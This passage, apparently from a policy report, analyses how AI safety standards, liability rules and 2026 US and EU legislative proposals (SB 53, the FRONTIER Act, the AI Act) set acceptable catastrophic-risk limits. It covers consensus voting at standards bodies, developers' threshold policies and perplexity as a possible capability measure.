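Texas law refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, so NIST can change the conditions of the defence without a vote in Texas. But the defence has little to do with catastrophic risk. The law's prohibitions mostly concern people who intend harm, such as someone who builds a system to encourage violence, so a developer that was merely careless wouldn't normally need the defence.

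California and New York grant no immunity, but their laws can still give a standard some force. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it uses national and international standards and what thresholds it applies. Under SB 53, it must also comply with that framework or face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises in its framework to follow a standard is therefore bound by it, though it can also promise less. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the state bills that became law were modest and mirror industry practice, while stricter bills failed.

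SB 813 would have changed the most. Its early version would have let a developer use a certificate as a defence when injured people sued, so the certifier's view of acceptable risk would have counted in court as well as with regulators.

### The federal bills of 2026

Several bills in Congress would tie legal consequences to a standard or an outside check. None had become law by early December, a month before the congressional term ends.

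The most detailed bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records that it was referred to two committees on 23 July. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of an incident that, in one of several listed ways, kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. It would require the largest developers to hire an independent verification organisation, which is a private assessor with a government licence.

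The bill divides the work of setting limits among four parties:

- Congress defines acceptable mitigation as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.
- A new Under Secretary of Commerce writes minimum rules for developers' frameworks and licenses the verifiers.
- Each verifier proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods.
- Each developer identifies the risk thresholds it uses and explains how it draws on widely accepted national, international and industry practices.

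ISO and NIST have no guaranteed role, though the Under Secretary or a verifier could adopt their work. Elected legislators would choose the test for acceptable risk in public, which no AI standard has offered. But the result of the test depends on estimates. Suppose a model brings benefits worth $40 billion a year, and a verifier puts the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster at 1 in 1,000. The expected loss is $10 billion a year, so the model passes. If a second verifier puts the chance at 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion a year and the model fails.

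The bill's definition is also less strict than Hand's in one way. The first verifier could pass the model even if a $50 million safeguard would halve the risk, because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. Hand's formula would require the safeguard, since it prevents an expected loss of $5 billion. The Under Secretary's minimum rules could close this gap in the definition.

Verifiers would get strong protection from lawsuits, but developers would get no immunity. People harmed by a model could sue its verifier only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A verifier that followed its obligations and the official rules could not be guilty of such misconduct.

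Fathom, which campaigns for independent verification, argues that competing verifiers will improve their methods faster than they would under a law with one fixed test. It also says the bill holds verifiers accountable, because the government can revoke a verifier's licence if its work fails in practice. Without immunity, few firms might be willing to verify a model whose failure could cost billions. But losing a licence after a catastrophe is a mild penalty. Developers would also choose among the verifiers, so a lenient one could win business for years before anything went wrong.

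The bill would override state laws that impose new duties on developers for disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting on catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, a sponsor, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States would keep laws that apply to everyone, which should include negligence and product liability.

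An earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, gave a larger role to CAISI, a standards agency. CAISI would have written voluntary standards, and the act would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI's director would also have licensed the verifiers. The July bill gave that power to the Under Secretary. Its override of state laws covers fewer subjects but has no end date.

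Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists other proposals that differ on liability. The RISE Act would give some developers immunity if they met safe-harbour conditions, while the AI LEAD Act would create a federal right to sue. In the Senate, negotiators have discussed a duty to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, a government power to block releases, and an override of state AI laws. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

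Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. The bill would let evaluators work without a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill could make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic promised changes after the criticism.

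### A lax limit and sixty deaths

Suppose the Commission has cited a process standard for models with systemic risk. The standard requires each developer to set a limit on uplift, justify it and test against it. Most developers choose five percentage points. One chooses 20, measures 15 and releases its model in Europe and the United States. An attacker then uses the model to make a toxin that kills 60 people. A filter costing $2 million a year would have cut the yearly chance of such an attack from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

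| Regime | What authorities could do | What the victims' families could claim |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rebut the presumption and impose a fine, or demand safeguards or a recall | Nothing under the Act |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Nothing | Compensation, if they prove a defect that caused the deaths |
| US negligence law | Nothing | Compensation, if a jury finds carelessness that caused the deaths |
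| Colorado, old law or new | Nothing, because neither covers this harm | Nothing under the statute |
| Texas | Probably nothing, because the developer intended no harm | Nothing under the statute |
| California and New York | Seek penalties for breaking the disclosure, framework or reporting rules | Nothing under the statutes |
| SB 813, if enacted | Review the certifier's approval | Possibly nothing, if the model had a certificate |
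| FRONTIER Act, if enacted | Suspend the model if the danger is imminent, and revoke the verifier's licence if its work was at fault | Compensation from the developer under state law, but rarely from the verifier |

Under the AI Act, the developer's best argument is that it did what the standard required. The Commission could answer that the developer never properly justified the figure of 20. If the justification was thorough but unconvincing, the Commission would have to explain what limit the Act required, and it has no number to cite.

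The families would have a better chance in an American negligence case. If the attack cost $1 billion, the filter would have saved an expected $5 million a year for $2 million. The other developers' limit of five points would also count against the company. Its lawyers would cite the standard as evidence of care and argue that the attacker, not the developer, caused the deaths. The jury would probably have to decide whether such a crime was foreseeable.

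In Europe, the attacker's part in the crime wouldn't reduce what a liable developer owes the families. But the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so the developer could argue that its model merely supplied information, like a chemistry book. The families would reply that the software was defective because it should have refused, and no court has settled the question.

### Certainty for developers and the danger of a ceiling

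Supporters of legal rewards for following a standard have a reasonable case. A vague duty to be careful gives engineers little practical guidance, and a company that can't predict what a court will require may spend its money on lawyers. A standard lists specific tasks, which the company has more reason to finish if doing so earns a legal reward. The reward could also attract companies that would otherwise do no serious testing.

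A minimum standard risks becoming the most that the law can require. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court rejected a claim that a 1987 car should have had a driver's airbag. A federal safety standard had let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint, and five of the nine judges held that a lawsuit couldn't take that choice away, even though the statute behind the standard expressly preserved ordinary liability claims. An AI developer could try the same argument under the FRONTIER Act, on the ground that Congress had let it choose its own thresholds. The argument might well fail, but the bill's protection for general state law doesn't rule it out.

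Letting a standard limit a developer's liability is especially risky when the people who write it have aims other than safety. Article 40 of the AI Act, as reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, requires participants in standard-setting to "seek to promote investment and innovation in AI". That is a sensible aim for a standard on documentation, but if following the standard also ended a developer's liability for mass deaths, the committee would be weighing investment against injured people's right to sue.

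The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a developer's other duties would get their force from liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour. The argument is strong for harms a company can afford. It weakens as the harm grows, because a company worth $1 trillion can't pay for a $10 trillion disaster, and a court can act only after people have died. Liability therefore can't replace a limit that applies before release.

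How much legal protection a developer gets for following a standard should depend on what the standard specifies. If a committee has written a sound method for measuring uplift, a court can fairly presume that a developer who used it measured carefully, unless someone shows otherwise. Immunity for following a process standard is much harder to defend, because the developer would choose its own risk limit and the law would then protect it from lawsuits by people harmed by that choice.

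## 2025 to 2026: frontier AI risk reaches the consensus committees

The most likely result of current committee work on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) is a process standard that lets each developer choose its own risk limit. Committees in the United States and at ISO and IEC are working on risk frameworks and test methods. None of these projects appears likely to set a limit on catastrophic risk, partly because the committees work by consensus.

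### The INCITS project

On 16 June 2026, ANSI invited companies, officials, academics and civil society to help write a US standard called "Framework for Managing Unique Risks from Frontier AI". The InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS), which ANSI accredits, runs the work as project 594202x. According to ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the framework will cover every stage of managing risks to public safety and security, including advanced cyber and biological threats.

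ANSI doesn't name the project's proposer, but the Frontier Model Forum is closely involved. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, endorsed the project in ANSI's announcement and was listed to chair a panel on it at ANSI's July summit in Denver. The forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) describes the group as an "industry-supported non-profit" that draws on the expertise of its member firms. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the forum in 2023.

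The summit's draft programme, ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy through AI and Quantum* (2026), describes the framework as "drawing on the risk management processes published by leading developers". It also calls it "newly approved", which presumably means that INCITS had approved the project, since ANSI had begun recruiting participants only six weeks earlier.

Developers' policies are a practical place to start, because few other organisations have tried to manage these risks. But starting from them gives developers the same first-draft advantage that companies can have in JTC 21. ANSI's balance rules limit how many votes one group can hold, but not how much of the text comes from that group's documents.

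ANSI's *Accelerating the Digital Economy* (2026) reports that speakers at the summit discussed how capability thresholds could stand in for data that doesn't exist yet, and how to write standards abstractly enough to last. This suggests that the framework will tell developers to have capability thresholds, but it could do so without naming any capability too dangerous to release. INCITS doesn't appear to have published a draft as of December 2026.

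### Testing standards at ISO and IEC

ISO/IEC 42119-8, part of a series on testing AI, covers benchmarking, which scores a model on a fixed set of tasks, and red teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave. ISO and IEC also have preliminary work on the safety of AI models. Their committees use the preliminary stage for subjects that aren't ready for a formal proposal, so this work has no target date and may never become a standard.

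A testing standard can be complete without a limit on catastrophic risk and still affect which models pass. Suppose a red team has a 2% chance each hour of finding a way around a model's safeguards. Its chance of finding one would be about 18% in ten hours and about 87% in 100 hours. If a standard required only ten hours of testing, most models with this weakness would pass.

In July 2026, NIST released the first of its zero drafts, which contains templates for documenting datasets and models, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026). The Frontier Model Forum had welcomed NIST's plan for a separate draft on testing in 2025.

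### Developers' policies beside the older standards

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately reduced. They could define these thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates or other factors.

In October 2025, Ziosi and colleagues, a group led from Oxford, compared the safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international risk standards. The policies and the standards turned out to have nearly opposite weaknesses:

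| | Developers' safety policies | Risk management standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Mostly a preset list, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | Whatever risks the organisation identifies by a set process |
| Limits | Mostly capabilities, described in words | Criteria based on likelihood and consequences, which the organisation sets |
| Reasons for the limits | Seldom explicit | Expected |
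| Analysis | Mainly tests of the model | Several techniques, which general standards rarely specify |
| Review | Provided for in the policy | Every five years at ISO, and every three to 12 at IEC |

Anthropic gave one of the clearest explanations of its thresholds, which it modelled loosely on US safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. OpenAI had two levels, "high" and "critical", for each type of risk. Ziosi and colleagues couldn't tell whether a given level meant the same amount of risk for each type. The expected harm from a "critical" cyber capability might be far lower or far higher than from a "critical" biological one.

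Aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A developer that promises not to release a model that could "significantly help" a weapon-maker gives no comparable figure, which makes its limit much harder to interpret.

The policies had some features that the general standards lacked. Several developers run a quick test for early signs of danger and do a fuller assessment only if they find any. Some also invite outsiders to test their models, a practice that risk standards rarely mention.

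Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the strengths of both. Developers would have to justify their thresholds, connect them to the likelihood and severity of harm, and make the levels comparable. These changes would make a weak limit easier to recognise, but developers could still choose one because the recommendations don't include a maximum level of risk.

### Open problems in accepting risk

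*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists questions that a standard on frontier AI would have to answer. One is how to connect acceptance criteria to actual harm, since capability thresholds leave out much of what makes a harm likely. A developer also finds it harder to justify how strong its safeguards should be when they aren't designed to prevent a specific accident.

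Developers also respond differently when a model reaches a threshold. Meta used some thresholds as triggers for stopping development or withholding a release. Anthropic and OpenAI required stronger safeguards at each successive threshold. Two companies could therefore report that a model had crossed a "threshold" and mean quite different things.

Many policies also lack a safety margin, which the EU's code of practice requires. The margin allows for weak tests, safeguards that fail, and abilities that users discover after release. For example, a model that tests at four percentage points of uplift would pass a limit of five, but it may exceed that limit within months if better prompting can add two more points. A two-point margin would lower the limit to three, so the developer would have to act before release.

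Adding risks together is another unsolved problem. If a developer accepts a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from each of five independent dangers, the total yearly chance is about 1 in 2,000. In their policies, most developers assess each danger separately and don't say how much total risk is acceptable.

US regulators have dealt with a simpler version of this problem for rocket launches. Koessler and colleagues describe how the regulators used to apply a limit of 30 in a million to each of three dangers: explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. In 2016, they replaced these with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three combined, which kept the total about the same. Adding AI risks is harder because some involve deaths and others money or rights, and one danger can make another worse.

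Ziosi and colleagues also suggest who should work on each problem. For connecting acceptance criteria to harm, they list developers, standards bodies, researchers and affected members of the public, but not regulators. They do include regulators among those who could make developers apply their criteria more consistently. These suggestions are about who should do the research, so they don't show that a standards body should choose the level of risk. Ziosi and colleagues point out that in aviation the regulator sets the limit.

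### Ten members and one number

After a committee has dealt with sustained opposition, its draft must still pass a vote. ISO requires two-thirds of participating members in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes against, not counting abstentions or negative votes without technical reasons. CEN and CENELEC require support from at least 55% of the national members that vote, and those supporters' countries must contain at least 65% of the population of all the countries that vote.

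Suppose a committee has ten members from countries of equal size, and all of them vote. A draft needs eight votes under ISO's rules, because three votes against would exceed the limit of one quarter. It needs seven under CEN and CENELEC's rules.

The members disagree about what annual probability of an AI catastrophe is acceptable. The most permissive would accept 1 in 1,000, and the others 1 in 2,000, 5,000, 10,000, 20,000, 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000. Each supports any limit within a factor of five of its own and opposes any other. Permissive members fear that a strict limit would keep useful models off the market, while cautious ones fear that a loose limit would legally protect dangerous models.

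| Proposed limit on the yearly chance of catastrophe | Votes in favour |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 4 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 |
| 1 in 500,000 | 4 |
| No number: each developer sets and justifies its own | 10 |

No number can get more than five votes. One could get eight only if members tolerated a limit about 14 times looser or stricter than they wanted. The text without a number passes easily because permissive members give up nothing and cautious members at least get developers' reasons in writing. Two developers can then both comply even if one chooses a limit of 1 in 1,000 and the other chooses 1 in 1,000,000.

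The result depends on cautious members voting against a loose limit. If they accepted any limit as better than none, as the stricter countries do in Scharpf's model, a limit of 1 in 25,000 would get eight votes and pass. They might plausibly do this for a standard with no legal effect, but it is less likely if the standard makes a developer harder to fine or sue, because they might then prefer no limit.

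ISO's rule on technical reasons could also allow a limit that most members don't support. Four of the five opponents of a 1 in 10,000 limit think it would allow too many deaths. If they gave only that reason, ISO could exclude their votes, and the limit would pass by five votes to one. In practice, they would probably find a technical fault to cite.

The thousandfold range in this example is realistic. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite a British limit for transporting dangerous substances under which yearly odds of 1 in a million are acceptable. Under a Swiss limit for fixed installations and tunnels, odds of 1 in a billion are unacceptable. The activities differ, but a committee that looked to existing practice for a number would find little agreement.

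### Years of drafting and months between models

ISO's usual schedules for a new standard run from 18 months to three years, and European standards take six years on average. Leading developers release major models every few months. A developer that releases a new model every four months would release nine during a three-year standards project.

The delay harms test methods most. A committee might choose tasks that are difficult for current models, but by the time it publishes, every model might pass them easily. Even guidance that needs no committee vote can take too long. NIST's AI 800-1 still appears to have no final version more than two years after its first draft.

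A limit on risk should go out of date much more slowly. If society decides that a yearly chance of catastrophe above 1 in 1,000,000 is intolerable, the release of a new model is no obvious reason to change that limit. Koessler and colleagues make a similar argument, calling risk thresholds future-proof because developers remain free to find new ways to meet them.

Committees' expertise is most useful for test methods, which may need revising every few months. The level of acceptable risk could stay the same for years, but setting it isn't mainly a technical matter. Abstract wording would make a standard last longer, as the speakers in Denver discussed. But a sentence such as "the developer shall set appropriate thresholds" lasts mainly because it leaves the difficult decision to the developer.

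A committee could put the lasting requirements in a standard and the tests in a shorter document that it revises often. But small organisations that struggle to follow one project would then have to follow a continuous series of them.

### Regulators, committees or government institutes

Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds. They argue that companies have worse incentives because much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on outsiders, but they still prefer thresholds set by companies to none.

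They compare regulators with companies and say little about standards bodies. Their argument applies to a committee to the extent that its members work for developers or depend on them for income. A committee with no such ties would have better incentives than a company, but it would still need a mandate from the public.

Regulators don't always have a good method for choosing a risk threshold either. Koessler and colleagues found that some study the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, while most copy limits from other industries or countries. Few have systematically compared costs and benefits. Shipping regulators are an exception, but they borrowed aviation's ratio of benefits to deaths and measured the benefits by company revenue. For AI, revenue could miss much of the value of a scientific discovery. A regulator would also need enough expertise to check a developer's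 risk estimates. Otherwise, the developer could meet a strict limit with an optimistic calculation.

A second position is that public authorities should set the limit, while standards bodies should define the measurement and the process. ISO/IEC Guide 51 takes a similar approach, although it says only that tolerable risk depends on the values of society. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, from June 2026, says democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports an effort called Appia, which will turn international standards into practical criteria that outside assessors can check.

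Assessors need such criteria because they can't audit a vague duty. But the criteria could end up setting the limit. If a standard requires "appropriate" thresholds and the assessor's checklist accepts any uplift below five points, whoever wrote the checklist has chosen the threshold. The division of labour works only if a public authority has already set a limit for the criteria to apply.

The American advocacy group ARI (2026) wants the federal government to hold each major developer's safety policy to minimum standards. It says the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases of frontier models "based on unspecified criteria". That description calls for some caution, because the official review process is voluntary and ARI is arguing for a new law. If it is right, the government is already applying a threshold that it hasn't made public.

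Government AI safety institutes could also do more to write standards. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argues that they are well placed to do so because they combine technical expertise with public status. It proposes three models for their involvement. These could operate at the same time, with the institutes keeping the work consistent.

Institutes can test models and revise their methods faster than a committee of national bodies. But they depend on their governments' priorities, and the US institute stopped publishing its reports on particular models. Each institute also answers to only one country. A group of institutes could agree on how to measure uplift, but they would need authority from their governments to decide how much uplift everyone else must accept.

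### A limit based on perplexity

AI companies could also agree on a capability limit among themselves, without a standards body. They could raise the limit over time, provided a company shows it has adequate safeguards before going further. Perplexity is one possible measure for such a limit.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each word or piece of a word that actually comes next, and the calculation combines these probabilities:

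perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities)^(1 ÷ number of predictions)

If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. This means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better prediction means lower perplexity, so a capability limit would be a perplexity that models may not go below without further safeguards.

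The measure gives a single number that a developer can calculate during training, without recruiting novices or building a laboratory test. Companies could compare models directly if they used the same text and scored it the same way.

But perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. A developer could also game it by making a model worse at predicting the chosen text and no worse at anything else. And a limit on perplexity could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software or planning an attack without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so a company at the limit could keep making its model more dangerous.

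Perplexity is also less directly related to actual harm than a test of biological or cyber capability. It may be more useful as an early warning, like the EU's compute threshold, that companies should run other tests.

The companies could probably agree on a limit faster than ISO could, since there are fewer of them and they need no national votes. But people outside the companies would have no vote on the limit or on whether the safeguards were adequate. That would fit poorly with OpenAI's June blueprint, which says choices about the pace of AI should be made "through democratic processes". Governments could reconcile an agreement among companies with democratic processes by adopting the limit themselves and deciding what evidence a company must produce before exceeding it.
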